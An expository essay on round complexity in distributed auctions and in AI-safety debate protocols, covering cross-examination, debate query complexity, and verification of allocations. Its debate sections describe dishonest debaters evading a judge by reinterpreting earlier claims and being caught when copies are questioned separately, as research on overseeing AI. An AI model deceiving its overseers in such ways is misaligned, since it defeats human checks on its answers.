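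This bound is specific to demand queries. On the blackboard, a bidder can answer a demand query by writing one item's name, so algorithms for demand queries also work there. Lower bounds for the blackboard therefore apply to demand queries, up to a logarithmic factor. Lower bounds for demand queries don't carry over to the blackboard, because bidders there may write any fact about their lists, such as whether the number of items is odd.

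A gap remains between the lower bound and the algorithm. Ignoring the division by r, the algorithm needs 2r − 1 rounds to reach the ratio that the lower bound allows for r rounds. Mehra and her co-authors explain that the gap is difficult to close because demand queries reveal extra information. When a query returns the tenth item in a ranking, it also reveals that the bidder doesn't want the first nine. The algorithm doesn't use this information, but a better one might.

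### Are log n rounds necessary?

Mehra and her co-authors prove that the algorithm that names random items reaches a ratio of 2 + ε, for any fixed ε > 0, in 2 ln n / ln ln n rounds, rounded up, with high probability. The formula gives 11 rounds for a million bidders and 17 for a trillion, although the theorem applies only to sufficiently large markets. This round count grows more slowly than log n, the order of rounds that the 2013 algorithms use. Alon and his co-authors believed that reaching a constant ratio with polylogarithmic messages requires on the order of log n rounds, and Assadi still described this as their conjecture in 2017.

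This is because the sum of chances above is at least about r/n^(1/r) for an unlucky bidder, and that bound reaches 1 when r^r = n. Since 7^7 = 823,543, this happens at about seven rounds for a million bidders, and in general at about log n / log log n rounds.

To refute the conjecture, the algorithm must also respect the message limit set by Alon et al., which applies to each bidder separately. The query budget of n per round doesn't ensure this, because it is a total and an algorithm could direct most of the queries to one bidder. But this algorithm sends at most one query per round to each bidder without an item, who answers with the name of a single item. Each bidder therefore writes at most O(log n) bits per round, so the algorithm also works on the blackboard within the individual limit.

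The conjecture is therefore false for every fixed ratio above 2, but it may still be true below 2. The auction with prices reaches a ratio such as 1.1 in O(log n) rounds, while Braverman and Oshman's lower bound for nearly optimal allocations is Ω(log n / log log n). For a million bidders, these two rates differ by a factor of about four.

### Without coin flips

The fast algorithms all depend on random choices. If bidders follow a fixed rule, such as naming the first free item on the list, they all name the same item in some markets. Dobzinski and his co-authors proved that a one-round protocol without random choices, in which each bidder writes ℓ bits, has a ratio of at least n/(8ℓ + 4 log n) in the worst case. For a million bidders and 20-bit messages, this bound is about 4,200.

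For demand queries, the difference grows with more rounds. Mehra and her co-authors show that without randomness, and with about n queries per round, reaching a constant ratio takes about √n rounds, up to logarithmic factors. For a million bidders, √n is 1,000, while the best earlier lower bound, about n^(1/3), is 100.

The proof uses an opponent who answers the algorithm's queries so that two different markets fit every answer. At least nearly half of the bidders can get an item they want in one market, but very few can in the other. A deterministic algorithm must output the same allocation for both, and that allocation can contain only a few valid pairs. A randomised algorithm avoids this problem because the opponent can't predict its queries.

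A simple algorithm uses roughly this many rounds. It handles the bidders in 1,000 batches of 1,000. For each bidder in a batch, it first finds 1,000 free items that the bidder wants, or all of them if there are fewer. This takes O(log n) rounds of demand queries. It then assigns items to the batch one bidder at a time. This takes no further queries, because a bidder with 1,000 options can't lose them all to the other 999 bidders in the batch, and any shorter list already contains every free item the bidder wants. The batches must run one after another because the items available to each depend on which ones the earlier batches took.

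This lower bound also applies only to demand queries. It doesn't rule out a faster deterministic protocol in the blackboard model, where bidders can write other kinds of messages.

### Bundles of items

Rounds matter more when bidders value bundles, because an XOS or subadditive valuation can be too long to send in a message of length polynomial in the number of items m. Dobzinski and his co-authors found an r-round protocol with polynomial-length messages and an approximation ratio of r·m^(1/(r+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For a single round, they found a better protocol, with a ratio of about m^(1/3).

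Assadi proved a nearly matching lower bound in the blackboard model. With m items, r rounds and polynomial communication, the ratio can't be much better than m^(1/(2r+1))/r. For a million items, this expression is 100 for one round, 7.9 for two and 2.4 for three. A constant or even polylogarithmic ratio therefore takes Ω(log m / log log m) rounds, while about log m rounds are enough for a polylogarithmic one.

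In the one-round case of the construction, each of 10,000 bidders has a collection of exponentially many bundles of 100 items. A bidder's value for a set of items is the largest number of items that set shares with any one bundle in the bidder's collection. Each bidder has one special bundle, whose items don't appear in any other bidder's special bundle. The other bundles draw almost all their items from a pool of 10,000 that everyone shares. A single coin flip decides whether all the special bundles stay in the collections or all of them disappear. If they stay, every bidder can receive all 100 items in its special bundle, and the best welfare is 1,000,000. If they disappear, the best welfare is not much more than the 10,000 that the shared pool allows. But a bidder can't tell which bundle might be special, and a message of polynomial length reveals almost nothing about any particular bundle.

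For more rounds, Assadi replaces the bundles with smaller auctions. Every bidder seems to take part in exponentially many of them, but only one matters. Because these auctions overlap, the market grows much more slowly than in the construction of Alon and his co-authors. With a size parameter k, the r-round auction has k^(2r) bidders and (r + 1)k^(2r+1) items, so each extra round multiplies the number of bidders by k². For k = 10, one round needs 100 bidders, two need 10,000 and three need a million. Bidders who want a single item can't take part in exponentially many auctions, because their lists contain at most m items.

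Some protocols need little writing but many rounds. Assadi mentions one by Dütting and Kesselheim that reaches a ratio of O(log m) although each bidder writes only once. The bidders write in turn, and each may need to read all the earlier messages first, so n bidders take n rounds. For subadditive bidders, polynomial communication with enough rounds can achieve a ratio of 2, but getting below 2 by any fixed amount takes exponential communication no matter how many rounds there are.

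Assadi's theorem concerns *estimating* the best possible welfare rather than *finding* a good allocation. Any protocol that finds an allocation can also estimate the welfare by adding one round in which each bidder writes down the value of the bundle they would receive. So the lower bound also applies to finding allocations, with a loss of one round. That loss doesn't change the growth rate, but it matters when there is only one round to begin with.

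With one round, the best ratio for estimating welfare is about m^(1/3), or 100 for a million items, because Assadi's lower bound matches the protocol of Dobzinski et al. For finding an allocation, the lower bound is only about m^(1/4), or 32, so the best ratio could lie anywhere from m^(1/4) to m^(1/3). Braverman et al. proved that, for two bidders, estimating is strictly harder than finding in one round. Assadi therefore thinks a one-round protocol with a ratio of m^(1/4) may exist. Such a protocol would have to allocate the items without revealing how much welfare the allocation achieves.

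## What a round of debate adds to the judge's power

Extra rounds of debate let the same judge settle harder questions, whereas extra rounds in the auction raise the welfare that the bidders can reach. Suppose a judge can compare any two holiday destinations but has no time to go through thousands. If only Alice speaks and proposes Alaska, the judge can't tell whether anywhere is better. If Bob may reply, he wins by naming any better place, so Alice's only safe answer is the best destination. Irving and colleagues point out that one reply and one comparison are then enough to find it.

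### "There is" and "for every"

The formal definition replaces the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, meaning its running time is at most a fixed power of the question's length. Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. They take turns sending messages, and each message counts as one round and has length at most polynomial in the length of q. After the last message, H reads the question and the transcript and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

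With two rounds, Alice can force a win exactly if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". So there must be a message x such that, for every reply y, H declares Alice the winner. With four rounds, the condition becomes

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄: H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = 1.

Each choice may depend on the earlier ones, so Alice picks x₃ after hearing x₂. In every such game, one of the two players can force a win. A debate *decides* a problem if that player is always the one with the right answer, Alice when the answer is yes and Bob when it is no. This definition assumes the best possible play, so a debater who overlooks the winning reply can lose despite being right.

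### The ladder

Irving and colleagues list what the judge can settle as the number of rounds grows:

| Rounds, in turn | Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Questions the judge can answer alone | Does this completed Sudoku follow the rules? |
| 1 | NP | Questions where a yes has a proof that the judge can check | Does this Sudoku have a solution? |
| 2 | Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Questions where a yes means that some proposal survives every objection | Can a circuit of at most 100 gates replace this one? |
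| A fixed number k | ΣₖP, the k-th level | The same with k alternating moves | Can the first player win this game within k moves? |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | Everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player win a long game of Go with a limit on moves? |

In the circuit example, Alice writes down the smaller circuit and Bob looks for an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. The judge only has to run both circuits on that input. Without Bob, the judge would have to try every possible input, and a circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ of them.

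Complexity theorists linked the number of debate rounds to the judge's power long before AI debate. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits Stockmeyer and Wrathall with essentially proving in 1976 that debates with a fixed number of rounds match the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Chandra and Stockmeyer showed in the same year that polynomially many rounds give exactly PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe that each additional round adds power, but no one has proved it.

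All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they describe what a weak judge could learn from perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

Sometimes a question needs more rounds than the rules allow. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by proving this. If a debate about a game of Go is limited to 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will take longer. She then plays to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, the judge learns that the question needs a longer debate, which is much better than getting a wrong answer.

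### Fewer rounds, longer messages

The number of rounds a debate needs depends on how much a debater may write in each round. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,100 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576), when there are 82,025. The judge can test one number but not a million, so Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If she gives the correct 43,390 for the lower half, she must claim 38,710 for the upper half. That is 75 too many, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again points to a part with a wrong count, and so on. After 20 splits a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

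This debate takes 41 rounds, but the two sides write fewer than 400 bits in total. They could also finish in two rounds if Alice wrote a running count of the primes after every number in the range, which would take about 18 million bits. If her total is wrong, at least one entry doesn't follow from the entry before it. Bob points to such an entry, and the judge tests one number.

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe both methods for general computations. To halve a computation, Alice writes down the contents of the computer's memory at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. A computation of T steps takes about log T such exchanges, and each of Alice's messages is the size of the memory. In the two-round version, Alice writes out all T steps and Bob names one.

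For a million steps, halving the computation and writing it out in full may both be practical. For 2²⁰⁰ steps, halving takes 200 exchanges, but nobody could write out the full computation. The ladder needs many rounds partly because its messages are limited to polynomial length, just as the auction needs many because bandwidth is limited. If Alice could write exponentially long messages and the judge could pick out the few bits that matter, two rounds would be enough to settle every question in PSPACE.

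### Cross-examination

*Cross-examination* is a debate move in which one side writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single wrong step. The idea came from debates between people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles before a judge. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. When the other side attacked one part of an argument, dishonest debaters often escaped by reinterpreting their earlier statements to make that part look right.

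Barnes and her co-authors therefore let each debater question several copies of the opponent that couldn't communicate. A dishonest debater had to fix every detail in advance or risk two copies contradicting each other. Writing out the whole computation has the same effect, because it commits Alice to every step before Bob chooses one. Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context.

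Copies also mean that nobody has to write the long text. Each copy answers a question about one small part of it, so the text can be exponentially long. In theory, this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

### A million gates, two ways

Circuits illustrate the difference between many short messages and one long message. A *circuit* is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

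Take a small circuit that computes (a OR b) AND (c OR d), with a = 1 and b = c = d = 0. Its output is 0. Alice argues for 0 here, and Bob argues for 1. They can descend through the circuit one gate at a time:

1. The last gate is an AND gate. If it outputs 0, at least one of its inputs is 0, so Alice has to say which. She points to (c OR d).
2. Bob maintains that this OR gate outputs 1, so he has to point to an input that is 1. He can choose c or d, but both are 0.
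3. The judge reads the bit Bob chose, finds a 0, and rules for Alice.

In a larger circuit with alternating layers of AND and OR gates, the debaters continue this way until they reach an input. The side that is right always has a correct move, while the other side can only point to a bit whose value differs from what that side claims. Each move takes one bit, for left or right, so the debate has as many rounds as the circuit has layers.

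In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this descent from Karchmer and Wigderson's game in communication complexity. In the original game, Alice and Bob hold different private inputs, one on which a function equals 0 and one on which it equals 1, and they have to find a position where the inputs differ. The number of bits they must exchange equals the depth of the shallowest circuit for the function. In the adapted game, both debaters see the same input, and the judge removes the need for trust.

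For cross-examination, Alice writes the output of every gate. Suppose now that d is 1, so the circuit's true output is 1, but Alice still claims 0. If she writes 0 for (c OR d), that value doesn't follow from c and d. If she writes 1, both inputs of the AND gate are 1, so her final 0 doesn't follow. In a circuit of any size, a false output means that at least one gate's written value doesn't follow from its inputs, because if every value did, starting from the real input, the final output would be correct.

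Bob names a faulty gate. In a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, this takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, the value Alice wrote for the gate, and the gate's two inputs. That makes log(size) + 3 = 23 bits, and the depth of the circuit doesn't matter:

| Depth of a circuit with 2²⁰ gates | Descent: rounds | Descent: bits the judge reads | Cross-examination: rounds | Cross-examination: bits the judge reads |
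|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 2 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,001 | 2 | 23 |

The two rounds of cross-examination include a message of about a million bits. Descent is therefore attractive for a shallow circuit, because it uses only 20 bits of debate and the judge reads slightly less. For a deep circuit, the judge reads much less with cross-examination.

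### How little the judge has to read

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements judged by a person who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, debate with such a judge can still decide any problem in PSPACE, although they expected real people to make more mistakes this way.

In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors defined the *Debate Query Complexity* of a function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number ℓ for which some debate decides f while the judge reads at most ℓ bits. Bits of the input and the transcript both count, and the judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The debate may have any fixed length.

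Their main theorem identifies the functions for which a logarithmic number of bits is enough:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

The suffix "/poly" means the judge may also use advice of polynomial length, such as a table. This advice can depend on the input's length n but not on the input itself.

The proof that a judge can decide every function in PSPACE/poly by reading only O(log n) bits starts from an ordinary debate, in which the judge reads everything and then computes a verdict. Alice now does that computation too, by writing the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the verdict, and Bob points to a faulty gate. If the circuit has m gates, the new judge reads log m + 3 bits, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n. The proof in the other direction shows that a judge who reads so few bits can follow a table of polynomial size, in a debate of polynomial length.

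Brown-Cohen et al. illustrate the theorem with a million-bit input, for which they say the judge needs only about 20 queries whatever the problem. That figure omits the constant factor. If the original judge's circuit has n³ gates, or 10¹⁸ for a million bits, the formula gives 63 bits. This is still very few, but the number depends on the problem. The paper also leaves open whether debates between real language models can come close to such numbers.

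For many functions, the judge can't read much less than this. Each bit the judge reads can lead to two different next positions, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ positions to choose from in total. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, these positions must include all n, so ℓ must be greater than log n. For example, a circuit of 999,999 gates can determine whether a million-bit string contains an odd number of ones if each gate outputs whether its two inputs differ. Cross-examination then takes 23 bits, compared with a lower bound of 20.

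Letting the judge flip coins hardly reduces how many bits the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that a judge who flips coins and errs at most a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits for an n-bit input, or 17 for a million-bit input. For each input bit, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. They then write one transcript for both inputs, in which Alice argues as she honestly would on one and Bob as he honestly would on the other. A judge who doesn't read the bit where the inputs differ can't tell the two cases apart.

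The lower bound depends on counting the input bits the judge reads. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) counted only the bits of the debate. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE, a judge who flips O(log n) coins needs to read only a constant number of those bits. Their debaters write each move in a redundant code, so different moves produce texts that differ in many places. A few random samples are then likely to expose a false statement without Bob having to say where it is. If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice always wins. If it is no, the judge errs with probability at most one half, and repeating the check reduces this.

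### Why stronger lower bounds are hard to prove

It is difficult to find a problem in P for which the judge has to read noticeably more than log n bits, because cross-examination turns any small circuit into a debate in which the judge reads few bits. DQC(f) is at most log(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates in a circuit for f. A proof that DQC(f) is at least log n + 6 would therefore imply that log(size) is at least log n + 3, so every circuit for f would need at least 8n gates.

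When Brown-Cohen and his co-authors published this argument in February 2026, such a bound would have been a breakthrough, because the best lower bounds for specific functions of this kind were only small multiples of n. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) puts them at about 5n for circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and 3.1n for circuits that can use any two-input gate.

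On 24 November 2026, OpenAI posted a paper on matrix multiplication by one of its unreleased models. The paper also proves a lower bound for *element distinctness*, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the first lower bound of this kind that grows faster than linearly. OpenAI stated the bound for a type of network related to circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) adds a Lean proof that the bound carries over to ordinary circuits with two-input gates.

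Proving that the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits would therefore no longer improve on the best known circuit lower bound. Neither would log n + 100, because adding a constant to log n only multiplies the implied bound on circuit size by a constant. The amount added to log n would have to grow with n. The new circuit bound also doesn't imply that the judge must read a lot in debates about element distinctness. A small circuit guarantees a debate that requires little reading, but a problem without one may have another kind of debate that does too.

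### Deleting rounds that nobody reads

The proof of the main theorem includes an elimination argument that works in the opposite direction from the one for auctions. The judge can look at fewer than 2^ℓ positions in total, so a very long debate must contain exchanges (one bit from Alice followed by one bit from Bob) that the judge never reads on any input. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that the debaters can skip these exchanges one at a time until at most 2^ℓ remain.

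The debaters can skip an exchange that the judge never reads, even though later messages may depend on it. Suppose the judge never reads the seventh exchange. An honest Alice works out what she would have said in it, imagines that Bob replied with a 0, and moves on to the eighth. Her strategy wins against every opponent, including one who did reply with a 0, so it also wins the shorter debate. An honest Bob does the same with an imagined message from Alice.

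The bidders in the auction proof had to draw their invented round with the right probabilities, because the protocol only does well on average. An honest debater can imagine any reply, because a winning strategy works against all of them. Round elimination proves that short auction protocols can't exist, whereas this argument turns a working debate into a shorter one, which gives an upper bound on how long a debate has to be.

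That upper bound still allows up to 2²³ exchanges, more than eight million, when the judge reads 23 bits, so a small Debate Query Complexity doesn't mean that a few rounds are enough. Earlier results on judges who flip coins show even more clearly that the number of rounds can grow when the number of bits read doesn't. Drucker cites a theorem of Ko and Lin that for every problem on the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, there is a k-round debate, about either the problem or its negation, in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits. Condon and her co-authors also need only a constant number for PSPACE, with polynomially many rounds. So the judge can read a constant number of bits at every level from the first up to PSPACE, while the number of rounds ranges from one to a polynomial in n.

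Noisy human judgment can separate the two quantities further. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reviews studies on caffeine and learning and has to decide whether each one has a clear methodological flaw. People may disagree about that, so Alice estimates what share of people would see a flaw, perhaps 75%, and a random draw with that probability decides how the review continues. If she made all the draws herself and wrote out the review in one message, she could choose convenient results that were each plausible but extremely unlikely together. The protocol prevents this by having Alice and Bob make every draw jointly, one step at a time, so a review with T steps takes T rounds instead of two.

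The judge still consults people about only the one step that Bob challenges. The number of answers needed doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. If a shift of one percentage point in people's answers changes the probability of the final result by less than one point, the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers to that one question. A tighter proof might lower this number.

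## The auction problem judged by debate

Suppose the two debaters, Alice and Bob, know every bidder's valuation, while the judge knows none but can question the bidders. Two rounds are then enough to find the best allocation in a market of any size. The protocols below are derived from standard results about auctions and don't come from the literature on debate.

### Two competing proposals

In the first round, Alice and Bob each propose a complete allocation simultaneously. In the second round, all the bidders simultaneously state how much they value the bundle they would get under each proposal. The judge adds up the values for each proposal and carries out the one with the higher total, and whoever proposed it wins the debate. If the totals are equal, the debate is a draw.

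In the market of Ana, Ben and Cleo, suppose Alice proposes giving A to Ana and B to Cleo. The bidders report 1, 0 and 1, because Ben wants only A. Bob proposes the allocation that serves all three and wins three to two.

A debater who names an optimal allocation can't lose, because no other allocation has a higher total, and beats any opponent who names a worse one. If Alice names a worse allocation 10% of the time, Bob can win those debates and draw the rest by always naming an optimal one. Roughgarden (2017) explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that a pair of strategies in a zero-sum game is an equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy secures the best result that player can guarantee. Each debater can guarantee a draw here, so both always name an optimal allocation in every equilibrium. The approximation ratio is therefore 1, regardless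 of the number of bidders or the shape of their valuations.

With a million bidders and a million items, each proposal takes about 20 million bits, or 20 bits per item, which is long but manageable. Bidders who want a single item write only two bits each.

For bundles, the debaters' knowledge also saves a lot of communication. With two subadditive bidders, giving every item to the bidder who values the full set more guarantees half of the best possible welfare. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate*, proved that guaranteeing any fixed share above one half takes a number of bits exponential in √m for m items, no matter how many rounds the bidders use. Alice and Bob, however, can each describe an optimal allocation in m bits, one per item.

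The judge needs to question only one bidder if the debaters speak in turn. Alice first writes down an allocation and the value of each bidder's bundle. Bob may either challenge one of these values or propose a better allocation, again with a value for each bidder. If he proposes an allocation, Alice may challenge one of his values. The judge settles a challenge by asking that bidder, and whoever is wrong about the value loses. If Alice's allocation is optimal and her values are correct, Bob can claim a higher total only by writing a false value, which she can challenge. If her allocation is not optimal or a value is wrong, Bob has a winning reply. This takes at most four rounds, including the bidder's answer, and the judge asks one question instead of two million.

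### A proof that nobody could serve more

The judge in these debates accepts an allocation because a capable opponent found nothing better. When each bidder wants only one item, a single untrusted adviser can instead give a complete proof that no better allocation exists. The adviser knows every valuation, like the outsider who proposed an allocation to Ana, Ben and Cleo, and each bidder accepts or rejects the adviser's message. Economists call this setting the *verification scenario*, as Nisan and Segal (2006) explain in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*.

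A *vertex cover* is a set of bidders and items that includes at least one end of every line in the drawing that joins each bidder to the items on their list. The lines of an allocation share no ends, so a cover must include a different member for each of them. A cover with two members therefore proves that no allocation can serve three bidders. By Kőnig's theorem of 1931, the smallest cover has as many members as the largest number of bidders that an allocation can serve, so a proof of this kind exists for every number of bidders that is too large to serve.

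Now suppose Ben still wants only A, while Ana and Cleo would each accept A or B. The adviser gives A to Ben and B to Ana, and names A and B as the cover. Each bidder checks that any item they receive is on their list. Bidders outside the cover also check that the cover contains every item on their list.

| Bidder | List | Receives | Is the item on the list? | Is the whole list in the cover? | Writes |
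|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | A | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | A, B | B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleo | A, B | Nothing | – | Yes | Yes |

These three one-bit answers prove that the allocation serves two bidders and that no allocation could serve three. If the adviser had named only A as the cover, Ana and Cleo would have objected that B was missing. A cover can also include bidders. If Ana would accept anything and Ben and Cleo both want only A, then Ana and A form a cover, and Ana doesn't need to check her list against it.

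For a million bidders and a million items, the cover adds only two million bits to the 20 million for the allocation. Finding an exact solution doesn't take many more bits. *Nearly Optimal Communication and Query Complexity of Bipartite Matching* (2022) uses Kőnig's theorem to find one with O(n log² n) bits when two parties each know some of the lines. But that protocol needs many rounds, while the adviser's message and the bidders' replies take two.

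Bidders can also construct an approximate proof without an adviser. After the algorithm that names random items finishes, every bidder it served and every item it handed out can go into the cover. This misses only the lines between bidders without an item and items that are still free. Mehra and colleagues add one more round to identify the bidders on these lines, and put them in the cover too. With high probability there are few of them, so the cover proves that no allocation could serve many more than twice as many bidders as the algorithm did.

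Kőnig's theorem applies only if the lines run between two separate groups. For example, if three people would each share a room with either of the other two, only one pair can form, but a cover needs two people. For such networks, *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Graph Property Certification* (2025) uses a related theorem, the Tutte–Berge formula, to prove that no larger matching exists. The proof is still O(n) bits long.

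### Prices as proof

If bidders want bundles, the adviser can use prices. The adviser writes a price pⱼ for each item j and, for each bidder i, the highest *net utility* uᵢ that the bidder could get at these prices, where net utility is the value of a bundle minus its price. Suppose some allocation gives bidder i the bundle Sᵢ. Its value to the bidder can't exceed uᵢ plus the price of the bundle, or the bidder could get a higher net utility than uᵢ. So

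vᵢ(Sᵢ) ≤ uᵢ + (sum of pⱼ over the items j in Sᵢ).

Adding this up over all bidders counts each price at most once, because no item goes to two bidders. Therefore

welfare ≤ (sum of all uᵢ) + (sum of all pⱼ).

This holds for every allocation, every kind of valuation and all nonnegative prices. Each bidder can confirm their own uᵢ with one bit. The vertex cover is a special case in which items in the cover cost 1 and all others are free. In the example with three bidders, A and B each cost 1 and no bidder can gain anything, so the bound is 2.

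More generally, one price per item is enough to prove the exact optimum if bidders treat the items as substitutes in a strict technical sense, as all unit-demand bidders do. With other valuations, the bound may be too high. In Roughgarden's two-item example, the first bidder values the pair at 3 but a single item at nothing, and the second values either item, or both together, at 2. The best allocation gives the pair to the first bidder, for a welfare of 3. At a price of 1.5 per item, the first bidder can gain nothing and the second can gain 0.5, so the bound is 3.5.

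No prices give a bound below 3.5 in this market. If bidders could receive fractions of bundles, the first could take half of the pair, worth 1.5, and the second could take half of A and half of B, worth 2 in total. This allocation uses exactly one of each item and is worth 3.5. The price bound also holds for fractional allocations, so it can't be below 3.5. The lowest price bound always equals the value of the best fractional allocation, by a general theorem about linear programs called strong duality.

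*On Maximizing Welfare when Utility Functions are Subadditive* (Feige, 2007) shows how to turn any fractional allocation into a real one that keeps, on average, at least half of the value if all bidders are subadditive, and at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if they are XOS. The best prices therefore give a bound of at most twice the true optimum for subadditive bidders and at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the optimum for XOS bidders. An adviser who writes down an optimal allocation along with these prices proves that the allocation is within a factor of 2 of the optimum for subadditive bidders, or 1.58 for XOS bidders.

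Another of Feige's examples shows that the factor of 2 can't be improved for subadditive bidders. There are 200 towns, with a road between every pair, and 100 bidders compete for the 19,900 roads. A bidder values a set of roads at 2 if it includes all 199 roads of some town, and any other non-empty set at 1. Any two towns share a road, so only one bidder can own all the roads of a town, and the best possible welfare is 101. If each road costs 1/199, every bidder can gain 1 by buying all the roads of a town. The bidders' gains and the road prices each total 100, so the bound is 200. No prices can lower it, because a fractional allocation that gives every bidder 1/200 of each town's roads has a value of 200.

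### When the proof is too long to write

For arbitrary valuations, item prices may prove very little. Nisan and Segal showed that any message proving an allocation optimal must reveal prices that support it, but in general these prices include a separate one for every bundle. With two bidders and 40 items, even proving that an allocation achieves more than half of the best possible welfare can take about 138 billion bits.

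*The communication complexity of approximate set packing and covering* (Nisan, 2002) gives the lower bound of exp(Ω(m/k²)) bits on the length of a proof that welfare is low, for k bidders and m items. Roughgarden's presentation of the proof starts with a long public list of random splits, each dividing all the items among the k bidders. Each bidder privately likes some of the splits. A bidder values a bundle at 1 if it contains all the items they get in some split they like, and at 0 otherwise.

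If all k bidders like the same split, that split gives each of them a value of 1, so welfare is k. Suppose instead that no two bidders like the same split. If one bidder receives their share of split 7, a second bidder can be satisfied only by their share of a different split, such as split 12. With enough items, these two shares almost always overlap, so welfare is at most 1. For ten bidders and 10,000 items, there is a list of about 5 × 10²⁰ splits in which every two such shares overlap.

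The adviser can prove that welfare is k by naming the split that everyone likes. Proving that it is at most 1 takes far longer, as Radhakrishnan and Srinivasan showed with a counting argument:

1. Take any valid proof that welfare is at most 1, and consider all the private preferences with which the bidders would accept it. For each split, there must be some bidder who never likes it in any of these cases. Otherwise each bidder could have acceptable preferences that include the split. Since bidders check the proof only against their own preferences, they would all accept it in a market where everyone likes that split and welfare is k.
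2. That leaves at most k possibilities for each split in the markets that the proof covers. Either nobody likes it, or exactly one of the other k − 1 bidders does.
3. In all the markets where no two bidders like the same split, there are k + 1 possibilities for each split, because any of the k bidders may like it, or nobody.

With t splits, each proof therefore covers at most kᵗ of the (k + 1)ᵗ markets. The adviser needs at least (1 + 1/k)ᵗ different proofs, so some must be at least t log₂(1 + 1/k) bits long. For the ten bidders and 10,000 items, this is about 7 × 10¹⁹ bits, or nine billion gigabytes.

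The argument extends to subadditive bidders if we add 1 to the value of every non-empty bundle. This makes all the valuations subadditive and changes the two possible levels of welfare from 1 and k to k + 1 and 2k. So with many bidders and far more items, no proof of manageable length can always establish a ratio below 2 by a fixed amount. Item prices already achieve 2, so for subadditive bidders they are about as good as a short proof can be.

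With a rival debater, the judge doesn't need the adviser's proof, which has to rule out every better allocation. Alice claims that no allocation is worth more than 1, and Bob only has to find one that is. If her claim is false because everyone likes the same split, Bob can name the allocation worth 10. Naming it takes about 33,000 bits, and each bidder confirms their share with one more bit. If Alice is right, Bob has no such allocation to name.

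### Why the auction lower bounds still hold

The debate protocols don't contradict the lower bounds on auction rounds, because those bounds limit how quickly bidders can combine information that each holds separately. Alice and Bob have all of that information before the first round.

Nisan and Segal describe a general method for verifying the result of any auction protocol that doesn't use coin flips, however many rounds it has. An adviser who knows every valuation writes out the entire exchange in one message, and each bidder checks that the lines under their name are what they would have written. This turns a ten-round auction into one message from the adviser and one round of yes-or-no answers. The method reduces the number of rounds but not the length of the exchange, so lower bounds on the number of bits may still apply to an adviser.

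Nisan's bound is one of these. It doesn't apply to the debate because it concerns messages that prove a claim on their own, and Bob's silence doesn't prove Alice's claim. His silence is good evidence only if he would have found a better allocation had there been one.

### Weak debaters, dishonest bidders and an isolated judge

If both debaters miss the better allocation, the judge cannot tell. In the market with ten bidders, each debater might propose an allocation worth 1, even though one of the 5 × 10²⁰ possible allocations is worth 10. Two copies of the same AI model might well miss the same allocation.

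Such mistakes are plausible because finding the optimum can be hard even for debaters who know every valuation. Fast algorithms exist for bidders who want one item each. But for subadditive bidders, Feige proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed share of the optimum above one half. His proof uses bidders like those in the road example, but on arbitrary road networks. Fully satisfying many of them requires finding many towns with no direct road between any two, which is a well-known hard problem. These are worst-case results. Nisan and Segal wrote in 2006 that software could already solve auctions with hundreds of items exactly and find nearly optimal allocations for thousands, when given the valuations.

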